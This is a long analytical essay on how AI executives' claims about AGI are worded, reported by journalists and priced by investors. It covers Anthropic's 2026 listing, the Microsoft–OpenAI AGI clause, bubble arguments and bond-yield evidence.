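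The last way of wording these claims is to say that AGI is already here. Two AI researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argued in 2023 that then-current chatbots were AGI because they could do so many kinds of tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that a system also has to be reliably correct. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has speculated that some models have reached a kind of AGI because Claude programs about as well as Anthropic's top engineers. Programming at that level is impressive, but it is evidence about only one occupation.

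A claim that AGI has arrived has no deadline, so nobody can disprove it by waiting. People could object that the world looks much the same as before, but Altman's description of AGI allows for that. In 2024 he said that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", and that people would probably not agree on the month or even the year it came (Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*). He has also said that after AGI "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way". He may be right, but then AGI would be a much less dramatic event than many people thought they were hearing about, and a claim to have built it would mean correspondingly less.

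### Is the vagueness useful?

Several scholars argue that this vagueness serves the companies, whether or not anyone planned it. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) notes that ordinary hype fades because it depends on urgency and people soon find out whether the product works. "Deep hype" lasts because it promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check the promise now.

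On this account, nine kinds of uncertainty sustain the promise of AGI. Four concern what AGI is, what it is for, when it will come and what it will be worth. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Leaders fill these gaps with stories that people take seriously because they come from scientists and engineers. The stories attract investment, which makes them seem more credible and so attracts more investment. If one promised use of AGI disappoints, there are always other promised uses.

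This is a plausible account of how a belief could survive repeated disappointment. The evidence for it is a set of statements, interviews and company documents from AI leaders, but Belsunces Gonçalves gives no rule for choosing them, so readers cannot tell how typical they are. Some fit the account badly. For example, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a very definite forecast in 2011 when he said there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. The paper presents this forecast alongside later dates from Altman, Amodei and Hassabis as a sign of shifting timelines, but the four may simply disagree.

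Belsunces Gonçalves also calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". That premise is harder to defend now that people disagree partly about whether AGI is already here. Without it, a critic has to show that executives made particular claims that went beyond the evidence at the time.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looks at how executives claim the authority to describe the future in the first place. The material is just two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about 1,000 words, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, of about 10,000. Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

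- Each author distances himself from hype, or at least concedes some risk, and then makes enormous predictions.
- Each presents AGI as the next step in human history, and not as the result of choices by particular companies and investors.
- Each admits to dangers without letting them change the conclusion.
- Each makes his company seem necessary to the future he describes while hardly mentioning that it is a business. Neither mentions competitors or revenue, and "we" slides between humanity and the firm.

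Since the companies compete and their leaders have very different styles, Barkett argues that the likeness comes at least partly from the companies' position. A simpler explanation is that Amodei used to work at OpenAI and the two men came to believe many of the same things. Two essays are too little evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

They also poorly represent what Amodei thinks about risk. He wrote in the essay that he usually talks about dangers and was making an exception, and his next long essay was mostly about dangers. Barkett's best point is that a disclaimer should narrow the claims that follow it, yet Amodei warns against grandiosity and still predicts a doubled human lifespan. But Amodei does limit his claims. He lists things that would slow down even a very intelligent machine, such as the time that experiments on living cells take, and he rejects the idea that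 AI would transform the world in days. Barkett reads this list mainly as an attempt to make the predictions look calculated. If admitting limits counts as a bid for authority, it is hard to see what Amodei could have written to avoid that criticism.

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) coins the term "glosslighting" for using a familiar word in a technical sense, so that listeners think of the familiar meaning and the speaker can retreat to the technical one if challenged. One example is "agent", which ordinarily means something that has intentions and can be responsible for what it does. The paper describes an AI agent as a loop in which a program generates text, uses software tools, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Other examples include "hallucination", "reasoning", "introspection" and "alignment".

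LaCroix and colleagues mention AGI only in passing, but their idea applies well to it. OpenAI's definition, published in 2018, referred dryly to economically valuable work. The headline of The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described the planned machines as having "real intelligence". OpenAI benefited from the headline's description while committing itself only to its own definition.

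The argument requires only that the misunderstanding was foreseeable, not that anyone meant to mislead. This makes the charge easier to prove but less damaging to an executive's integrity, since people can use their field's ordinary vocabulary in good faith. LaCroix and colleagues do imply a purpose at one point, when they say that the "end-goal" of both hype and panic about AI is the accumulation of capital, but analysing words cannot establish that. They also did not test what readers took the words to mean. Barkett acknowledges the same limit, that close reading cannot show whether anyone was persuaded.

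### Are warnings of catastrophe advertising?

AI executives often warn that their products could be catastrophic. Some critics think these warnings are another way of selling the products, because technology that might end the world sounds very powerful, and investors like powerful technology. The warnings may also draw attention away from present harms and make the executives who give them look like responsible people who should be in charge.

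Critics often call this "criti-hype", a word they take from Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology. In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, Vinsel used it for criticism that accepts a promoter's exaggerated claims and merely turns the promised benefits into threats. He was complaining mainly about academics and journalists. Applying the word to executives goes further, because they may be exaggerating their own product's powers on purpose, whereas an academic who exaggerates them helps the maker from outside the company.

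Belsunces Gonçalves makes the charge more broadly, using "wishful worries" to mean imagined threats that draw attention away from current problems. One example is Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers a system of identity and finance for a world with advanced AI, so Altman would be promoting the problem while selling a product meant to solve it.

One reply is that some leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In its 2018 charter, published before it had a commercial model, OpenAI warned of a race that would leave no time for safety precautions. It also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that got close to AGI first, and to start helping it. This is good evidence against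 the idea that the companies invented the danger to promote a chatbot, but weaker evidence about why they repeat the warning now. OpenAI also said in the charter that it expected to need "substantial resources", so it already had a reason to impress donors and recruits.

Another reply is that people with no AI company to promote say the same things. Belsunces Gonçalves names three of them: Geoffrey Hinton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. In *Time* that year, Yudkowsky called for a complete shutdown of advanced AI development, which is unlikely to have been an attempt to promote it. Belsunces Gonçalves groups these men with the "cyberlibertarians" and argues that talk of extinction reinforces calls for unregulated progress, but Yudkowsky called for the opposite.

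Independent support for a view shows that an executive could have reached it honestly, but not that the view is correct or that every executive who expresses it is sincere. A sincere warning can also be good publicity. Amodei talks more about risks than benefits partly because he worries about sounding like a propagandist. Readers who trust him will find that scrupulous, but suspicious readers will notice that he has identified which message is more believable.

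The charge combines a claim about motives with a claim about effects. Old blog posts and outside experts bear on the motives. Testing the claim about effects would require measuring whether warnings make investors keener or customers more impressed, which the scholars who make the charge have not done. A leader's actions reveal more about his motives than the warning itself does. If he tells the public that AI could be catastrophic and then lobbies against every rule that would cost him money, the theory that the warnings are advertising looks much more plausible than if he accepts the rules.

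### From the interview to the headline

Most people learn what executives think from journalists. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), the best-known count of where AI news comes from, examined eight months of coverage by six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. About 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

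The figures suggest that industry largely decided what the news was about, although quoting an executive is not the same as endorsing him, and companies were building many of the things worth reporting. The figures also predate ChatGPT. Roe and Perkins (2023) studied British headlines about AI from the first five months of 2023 and found that impending danger was the most common theme, so the tone had evidently darkened in some coverage. Because they studied headlines, their results do not show whether reporters had stopped relying on companies, and executives were themselves giving some of the warnings.

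Reporting can also change a claim. In the April 2024 interview, Musk guessed that AI would "probably" be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. He also said that if AGI meant being smarter than the smartest human, it would probably come "next year, within two years". Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, kept "my guess" and "probably" in the text, but the headline included neither. *Musk predicts AI smarter than the smartest human by next year*, in the Otago Daily Times, used the more demanding comparison. Rella (2024) used "any human" in *Elon Musk Says AI Technology Will Be Smarter Than ‘Any Human’*, Cheddar's headline used "some humans", and DailyAI wrote "smarter than a single person".

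These are different forecasts. AI was arguably already smarter than some humans on the day Musk spoke, while being smarter than the smartest human might require it to beat every specialist at their own subject. Anyone who later checks the forecast will reach a different verdict depending on which article they read. Musk is partly to blame, since he gave two versions himself. Cheddar did warn its readers that he is notoriously inaccurate about timelines.

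Some reports on Amodei's January 2026 essay also dropped his hedges. Fortune (2026) kept the hedge, reporting that powerful AI "may" materialise in as little as one to two years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described his "strong belief" that "within a year or two" the world would face a country of geniuses in a datacenter. Amodei had given that timeline only a "decent chance" and was strongly confident only about the next few years. If the prediction has not come true by 2028, a reader of Axios could wrongly conclude that he had broken a promise.

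Sometimes no reporter seems to have tested the claim. After Huang's announcement in September 2026, the websites of radio stations in Michigan and California carried the same item under the same headline, tagged as AI-assisted (WTKG's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (2026) and KOGO's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (2026)). The summary called the news a significant milestone. It added that OpenAI had not confirmed that the model was AGI, which is a sensible caution but implies that OpenAI is the proper judge of its own product.

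## How AGI claims attract investment

Investors can respond to claims about AGI by buying shares, and AI developers need their money. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2019 announcement that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in it. OpenAI said that increasingly powerful AI would take "a lot of capital" because computing power is expensive. It thought selling a product to cover the cost would change its focus, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft instead. OpenAI had some research but almost nothing to sell, so Microsoft was mostly paying for technology that OpenAI promised to develop.

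### How a promise becomes a data centre

An AI company promises AGI, or something close to it, and investors give it money. The company spends the money on chips, data centres and researchers, who produce better models. Those models make a bigger promise believable, and the company goes back to investors for more money.

Altman gave an example of that last step in September 2025, at an 800-acre data-centre site that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank were building in Abilene, Texas. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he said the site was a small fraction of what they were building, and that all of it would be too little to meet the demand for ChatGPT. He had also said that OpenAI had models more advanced than GPT-5 but lacked the infrastructure to release them. Both statements presented progress as a reason to spend more. Outsiders could see that ChatGPT was popular, but they could not check his claim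 about the better models.

Sociologists have studied loops like this since the 1990s. In his 1993 thesis *Promising Technology*, Harro van Lente described how promises turn into requirements. An engineer says something will be possible, funders and colleagues write it into their plans, and the engineer then has to deliver it. Rivals have to deliver it too, or explain why they are behind. The standard example is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Chip makers planned around the forecast, which helped make it true.

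*The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) drew this work together and argued that expectations attract money, coordinate people who may never meet, and make a project respectable before it has results. It also discussed the idea that people close to research often see more uncertainty in it than people further away. AI is at least a partial exception, since AGI researchers have tended to give earlier dates for AGI than other AI researchers have.

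Investors have to act on promises before there is evidence to check them. The sociologist Jens Beckert, in *Imagined Futures* (2016), calls the beliefs they act on "fictional expectations". Investors in AGI companies have no data on returns from earlier ones, so they imagine a future and act as if it will happen. Such expectations can turn out to be true, as they did for people who invested in successful railways and had to imagine the passengers. The concept describes well how investors cope with uncertainty, but it applies equally to good and bad investments, so investors cannot use it to distinguish between them.

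The economist Robert Shiller's *Narrative Economics* (2019) offers an explanation of why some stories reach so many investors. Shiller compares stories to diseases. A story spreads if each person who catches it passes it to more than one other person on average before losing interest, and otherwise it dies out. If 100 people believe a story and each convinces an average of 1.2 others, who do the same in turn, the tenth round brings in about 620 new believers. With an average of 0.8, it brings in about 11. A story's accuracy matters in this model only if it makes people more likely to repeat the story. One of Shiller's examples is the fear that machines will take everybody's job, which has returned in several forms since the nineteenth century. It is often hard to tell whether a story affected the economy or economic events led people to tell the story.

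The loop between AGI claims and investment is more than a story because money buys more computing power, which has so far helped to produce better models. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd named four drivers of progress that he expected to keep working until 2028: larger training runs, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), giving models longer to compute an answer, and software that lets them work as agents. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd reports that all four were still working as of October 2026. Buyers of expert systems in the 1980s did not benefit from extra spending in the same way, because adding rules also gave them more rules to maintain.

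The loop can also run in reverse. If models stop improving quickly, investors find the company's next promise harder to believe and supply less money. The company then buys fewer chips, and its models improve even more slowly. It still owes money for the data centres it ordered when expectations were higher.

### Why a small chance of AGI can double a price

Investors do not need to think that AGI is likely in order to pay a lot for it. Take an invented company that would be worth $400 billion as an ordinary business and $20 trillion if it reached AGI. If investors put the chance of AGI at *p*, the company's expected value in billions of dollars is:

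400 × (1 − *p*) + 20,000 × *p*

At a 2.3% chance, the ordinary business contributes about $390 billion and AGI about $460 billion, for a total of about $850 billion.

| Chance of AGI | Value of the invented company |
|---|---|
| 0% | $400 billion |
| 1% | $596 billion |
| 2.3% | about $850 billion |
| 5% | $1.38 trillion |
| 10% | $2.36 trillion |

An investor who is almost 98% sure that the company will fail to build AGI should therefore still pay more than twice its value as an ordinary business. This makes vague claims valuable. An executive who says that AGI "could" arrive soon may only have to raise investors' estimate of the company's chance of success from 1% to 2.3% to add about $255 billion to its price, and nobody can reliably tell those two chances apart.

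Working backwards from the price to the chance of AGI is much harder. If the ordinary business is worth $700 billion, a price of $850 billion implies only a 0.8% chance of AGI. If AGI would make the company worth $5 trillion, and the ordinary business is worth $400 billion as before, the same price implies a chance of almost 10%. An observer who knows only the price cannot tell which assumptions investors are making.

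The $20 trillion is also a very generous figure. If it arrives in ten years and investors want a 10% annual return, it is worth about $7.7 trillion today, and the chance needed to justify the price rises to about 6%. Several companies might build AGI at about the same time and compete until their customers got most of the benefit. Governments might tax the profits heavily or take control of the technology. Just after SpaceX's listing in June 2026, Musk predicted that AI and robots would make goods so plentiful that money would eventually "stop being relevant", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. If he is right, any money SpaceX's new shareholders make from their investment will eventually be irrelevant.

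A warning of catastrophe needn't put investors off, even if they believe it. Anthropic's prospectus (the filing it published before its listing) warned of "catastrophic existential risks to humanity", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic prepares for potential $2 trillion IPO valuation*. An investor who cares only about money can largely ignore the worst of these outcomes when estimating returns, because every other investment would be worthless too.

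Expected value is a sensible guide for someone who makes many separate bets. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that venture capital firms back companies with no immediate profits because a few may grow enormously. A fund can lose its money on most of them and still do well, but a household that puts its savings into one AI company has no other investments to offset a loss.

### What investors paid for Anthropic

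Anthropic's November 2026 listing produced several valuations, which differed partly for reasons unrelated to opinions of AI. Investors had projected $2 trillion in August but expected $1.5–1.75 trillion by late October, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). In November the company offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) and The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) covered the same offer, but the latter valued the company at no more than $1.02 trillion.

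Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, points out that the prospectus supports two valuations, $1.02 trillion and $1.4 trillion. At $78 a share, these imply about 13 billion and 18 billion shares. The larger count probably includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive but do not yet hold. Anthropic sold the shares at $83, and they closed the first day at just over $97, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The $1.3 trillion valuation that Bhuiyan (2026) reports in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* matches the smaller share count. The larger count gives about $1.7 trillion. A reader who saw both numbers could easily mistake the difference in share counts for a change in investors' views of AI.

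Expectations fell between August and early November, even on the larger count. AGI claims were getting bolder at the time, with OpenAI announcing "the AGI era" and Huang declaring that AGI had arrived. If such claims were the main influence on the price, it would probably have risen. But OpenAI's announcement was about a model that competes with Anthropic's, which may have made Anthropic look worse. The Straits Times also lists investors' more ordinary worries about high spending, debt, regulation and whether AI companies could turn growth into profit. The Democrats' gains in the midterm elections had increased fears of scrutiny, especially of data-centre construction.

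The first day's trading is evidence of enthusiasm for Anthropic in particular. Its shares rose 17% above the offer price even as US stock indexes hit seven-month lows, as Stan notes. The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, but lost more than half of that gain by the close. CBS News quoted a comment that attributed the volatility partly to "wildly different opinions" about how profitable the company would be.

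Anthropic based its pitch to investors largely on its existing business. It said demand for Claude was driving fast revenue growth, and warned of safety risks, huge computing costs and fierce competition with OpenAI, according to The Straits Times. Securities law encourages such caution because shareholders can sue over misleading promises in a prospectus. But investors also see executives' essays and interviews, so they may have had chief executive Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses" in mind whatever the prospectus said.

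Singh reports that Anthropic has also made nearly $901 billion in infrastructure commitments to its suppliers. That is almost 14 times its annualised revenue in September 2026, which Todd puts at around $65 billion. "Annualised" usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so a fast-growing company has earned much less than that over the past year. This illustrates van Lente's point about promises and requirements, since Anthropic now needs much of the growth it hopes for to pay those suppliers.

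### Suppliers who invest in their customers

Some of the money for AI developers comes from companies that expect to get part of it back. Anthropic's cornerstone investors, who agreed to buy shares before the listing, included Google, Nvidia and TSMC, as Dina reports. Google rents computing power to Anthropic, Nvidia designs AI chips, and TSMC makes chips for both Google and Nvidia. Together, the cornerstone investors were to put in $26 billion. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI in a deal that also involved Amazon's cloud business, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026).

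In a hypothetical deal of this kind, a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends $8 billion of it on the chip maker's products. If those chips cost $2.4 billion to make, the chip maker is down only $4.4 billion in cash and holds shares that it bought for $10 billion. It also reports $8 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Its share price may rise as a result, which would make its next investment easier.

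Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is the best-documented case. According to Microsoft (2025), it held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, worth roughly $135 billion, after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services. Prior, in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026), reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and that OpenAI still owed it $6 billion at the end of that year. Corden, in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (2026), describes an analysis that traced about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI.

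These arrangements make booming sales of chips and cloud services less convincing evidence of demand for AI, because some of the money spent may have come from the sellers. In the late 1990s, telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their products, and lost a lot of it when the customers failed. An AI supplier that owns shares in its best customer can lose both its investment and those sales if the customer fails.

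A supplier can reasonably invest in a customer that has a good business, and it may know more about that business than most investors do. The risk depends on where the AI developer's money ultimately comes from. If most of it comes from people and companies who pay to use the models, the supplier has financed a growing market. The arrangement becomes dangerous when investors' money pays for everything, including the purchases meant to reassure investors.

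### The contract that put a price on AGI

For almost seven years, Microsoft and OpenAI had an agreement under which the arrival of AGI had direct financial consequences. Under its earlier terms, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences did not cover AGI, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six member board will decide when we've attained AGI*. These terms were meant to keep a potentially very powerful technology out of commercial use, as The Decoder explains. Microsoft was therefore helping to pay for a technology it would have no right to use if OpenAI succeeded.

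Since AGI has no agreed test, this gave OpenAI's board a lot of power over Microsoft. The companies reduced that power in 2023 by agreeing on a financial test, which The Information revealed in December 2024. According to the report, which Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, which was about $100 billion.

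The test makes more sense as protection for Microsoft than as a definition of intelligence. OpenAI could not end the licence before it was able to earn back the investors' money. But a system that could do every office job in the world would fail the test if competition kept profits low, and a mediocre chatbot with enough advertising might pass. The test also required only the ability to generate the profits, which left plenty of room for legal disputes.

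The clause became a bigger problem as OpenAI needed more money. According to The Decoder, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, and OpenAI discussed dropping the clause so that Microsoft would keep investing after AGI. Altman said the company had not expected to need such large investments and would have chosen a different structure if it had. The Decoder reported that by June 2025 Microsoft was refusing to approve OpenAI's restructuring because it wanted the clause removed.

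The settlement of October 2025 made AGI much less important to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone that the company had achieved AGI, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032, even if AGI came sooner. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. The settlement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself or with others.

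In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed, according to Microsoft. Two months later, they changed the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would pay it a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but other companies can now have one too. Willison and Directions on Microsoft both concluded that the AGI clause was gone.

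Microsoft had a good reason to bargain hard for the removal of the AGI clause even if it thought AGI was nonsense, because OpenAI might have declared AGI just to get out of the contract. Its bargaining therefore doesn't prove that it took AGI seriously. The negotiations do show that an undefined word is a poor basis for dividing billions of dollars. The companies tried a board's judgement, a profit target and a panel of experts, and in the end chose dates and a cap on payments.

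The change also made it easier for OpenAI to claim AGI. While the clause was in force, any announcement that AGI had arrived would have raised an awkward question about Microsoft's rights. That was no longer true by September 2026, when OpenAI declared "the AGI era". Nothing indicates that OpenAI had been waiting for the change, and GPT-6 Astra was strong enough to explain the excitement. But because the declaration no longer put money at stake between the two companies, it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI believed than it would have been a year earlier.

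### The case for a bubble

A bubble exists when people pay more for an asset than its likely earnings can justify, often because they expect to sell it to someone else for even more. Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, who study business history, looked for the causes in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019). They compared 88 technologies from a period of 150 years, including many that never had a bubble, which makes their findings more useful than a collection of famous crashes. They found that four conditions played a key role, and AI meets most of them:

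- **Uncertainty.** Investors cannot tell how a technology will make money or who will get it. This plainly applies to AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves, drawing on Goldfarb and Kirsch, adds that vagueness lets investors with different hopes commit to the same vision.
- **Pure-play companies.** Investors can buy shares in a business that depends mainly on the new technology. The public could do this much more easily once Anthropic listed. SpaceX shares also include rockets and satellites, and OpenAI has yet to list.
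- **Inexperienced investors.** Newcomers have less practice at resisting a good story. Ordinary savers can now buy Anthropic shares, but it is unclear how much of the price is due to them.
- **A good narrative.** The technology has to work as the hero of a simple story. Few technologies do this better than a machine that can do anyone's job.

Meeting these conditions makes a bubble more likely but does not prove that one exists. A bubble also would not mean that AI doesn't work, since investors can be right about a technology and still pay far too much for the wrong company. Amazon lost more than 90% of its market value after the dot-com boom and later became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Many other internet companies of the time disappeared, even though their founders were right that people would shop online.

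Bubbles sometimes leave useful infrastructure behind. Telecoms companies laid too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s, and internet companies later used it cheaply. AI data centres may be less useful after a crash because their chips go out of date much faster than cable does, though the buildings and power connections would last.

### The case for a justified bet

The best evidence against a bubble is that customers have spent far more on AI than most forecasters expected. Todd notes that superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had already reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many people considered wildly aggressive, projected that the largest AI company would have $38 billion in annualised revenue in September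 2026, well below Anthropic's $65 billion.

Todd's median forecast was that the leading companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, and he thinks this may be too high. But the revenue so far makes it hard to defend any 2025 prediction that AI companies would never find enough paying customers, or to argue that investors are buying only a story.

If investors are content to pay 25 times annual profit, and Anthropic eventually keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, a valuation of $1.3 trillion would require $52 billion in annual profit and $208 billion in annual revenue. Both assumptions are roughly in line with a successful technology company. Revenue of $208 billion would be a little over three times the annualised figure for September 2026. On the larger share count, the company would need about $270 billion. Given how fast its revenue has been growing, neither target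 looks outlandish.

The assumption about profit is more doubtful. Spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic's $901 billion in commitments would cost about $90 billion a year, which is more than its annualised revenue in September and over two-fifths of the $208 billion. Anthropic could afford this if customers kept paying good prices. But if rivals offered similar models for much less, it could have enormous sales and little profit, as airlines often do, and the benefit would go to customers rather than shareholders.

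This calculation does not require AGI. A company could reach $208 billion in revenue by selling very good software, so investors might buy Anthropic shares whether or not they believe Amodei's essays. This makes it difficult to say how much AGI claims add to the share price. Interest rates and bond prices may be a better indicator, because they should change if investors expect AI to transform the whole economy.

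AGI claims probably mattered more in 2019, when OpenAI had little else to offer Microsoft, than in November 2026, when investors could look at Anthropic's sales. They may still matter a great deal to decisions about what to build. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion does not by itself justify almost $901 billion in commitments, so the company and its suppliers must expect AI to become far more useful.

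## How markets and the law test executives' claims

Government bond prices may be better evidence than share prices of whether investors believe in AGI, because bond prices depend partly on how much wealth people expect to have. Courts and regulators can also test executives' claims, but they mostly consider whether the speaker misled somebody rather than whether AGI is coming.

### Why AGI should raise interest rates

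The real interest rate is what a lender earns above inflation. Three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, argued first in an essay and then in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), that long-term real rates should be high if investors expect AGI soon. They considered two extreme outcomes: AI raises world economic growth above 30% a year, or it kills everybody. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be either far richer or dead in a few years. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract money.

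The standard formula for this is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate. *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, which includes the chance that they won't live to see it. *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With *ρ* at 1% and *γ* at 1, 2% growth implies a real rate of 3%, and 30% growth implies 31%. A 5% annual chance of extinction would raise *ρ*, and therefore *r*, by about five percentage points.

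Actual rates were far lower. At the end of 2022 the American 30-year real rate was 1.6%, and real rates had never passed 5% in Chow and colleagues' data. They concluded that either AGI was probably decades away or investors were badly mistaken. If investors were mistaken, anyone who knew better could make money by betting that rates would rise.

The 31% figure assumes everyone is certain about AGI, and a small chance would raise rates much less. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth jumps to 30% and stays there, and otherwise expect 2%. A 30-year bond pays the same amount either way, but in the AGI future people are so rich that the payment hardly matters. Investors therefore value the bond almost as if it paid out only in the other 90% of cases, so its price drops by about 10%. Spread over 30 years, that raises the rate from 3% to only about 3.4%. Even a 50% chance of AGI would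 raise it to only about 5.4%.

Share prices and bond yields can therefore reflect the same odds of AGI even when they seem to imply different ones. A 2.3% chance of AGI could double the share price of the previous section's hypothetical company but would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the 30-year rate. Low real rates are good evidence that investors are not confident of AGI, but they don't show that investors dismiss it.

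### How bond yields react to new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that bond yields, the annual returns bonds offer at their current prices, fell when impressive AI models came out. The Ramsey rule implies that yields should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth.

The study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and were still lower about six weeks after the release. The decline usually began before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

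Many other things move bond markets, so the economists also measured yields around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. In a window of 15 trading days on each side of a date, random dates produced results this extreme about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. In a window of 30 days, the figure was about 13%, which is weak evidence. A second test with different assumptions gave 8% and 15%.

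The pattern was clearer when Andrews and Farboodi took account of how each release changed forecasts of when general AI would arrive, using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The expected date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17. In the shorter window, the chance of such an extreme result for those releases was under 1%. Yields on inflation-protected bonds moved in the same way, so changes in expected inflation cannot fully explain the fall.

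Investors therefore seem to react to AI progress, but it is hard to say what they think it means. Taken literally, the simplest model implies that each release lowered either the annual growth investors expect, by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance they assign to an extreme outcome (extinction or an economy of unlimited plenty), by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.5 and 2.9 points. Both totals are surprisingly large, and it would be odd for better AI to lower people's expectations of what AI will do.

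AGI could lower interest rates if its gains go to a few people. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Owners of risky assets get rich, but the people who buy safe bonds may lose their wages to automation, so they have more reason to save. Rates could also fall if the newly rich save most of their gains.

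Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They replied that asset prices mostly reflect the wishes of people with money, so even if only a small elite became very rich, interest rates would rise because that elite would have little desire to save. They also doubted that the economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. Their first reply is weaker if the elite holds shares and leaves bonds to other people, as in Maresca's model.

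In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron also question whether falling yields are bad news for growth. One version of their argument is that faster growth would help the US government pay its debts, making its bonds safer. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should also fall, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price.

Another problem is that few people may be trading on AGI at all. Most buyers of US government debt are pension funds, banks, central banks and others with more ordinary reasons to own bonds. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 can bet against 30-year bonds, and would make a lot of money if other investors came to agree. If the 30-year real rate rose from 3% to 5%, a bond that made a single payment in 30 years would lose about 44% of its value. But the bet could lose money for years first, and if other investors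 weren't convinced until AGI arrived, the trader would make the money when it was least useful. Most people who expect AGI soon would probably rather buy Nvidia shares than bet against bonds.

All this evidence concerns the models themselves. Andrews and Farboodi did not measure how markets react when an executive gives an interview, so their results can't show whether investors believe what executives say about AGI.

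### Yields in late 2026

Real yields have since risen substantially. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years. He thought the rate would be far higher if investors believed what people in San Francisco believed about AI. But he conceded that bond yields could not reveal much about milder possibilities, such as 5% annual growth.

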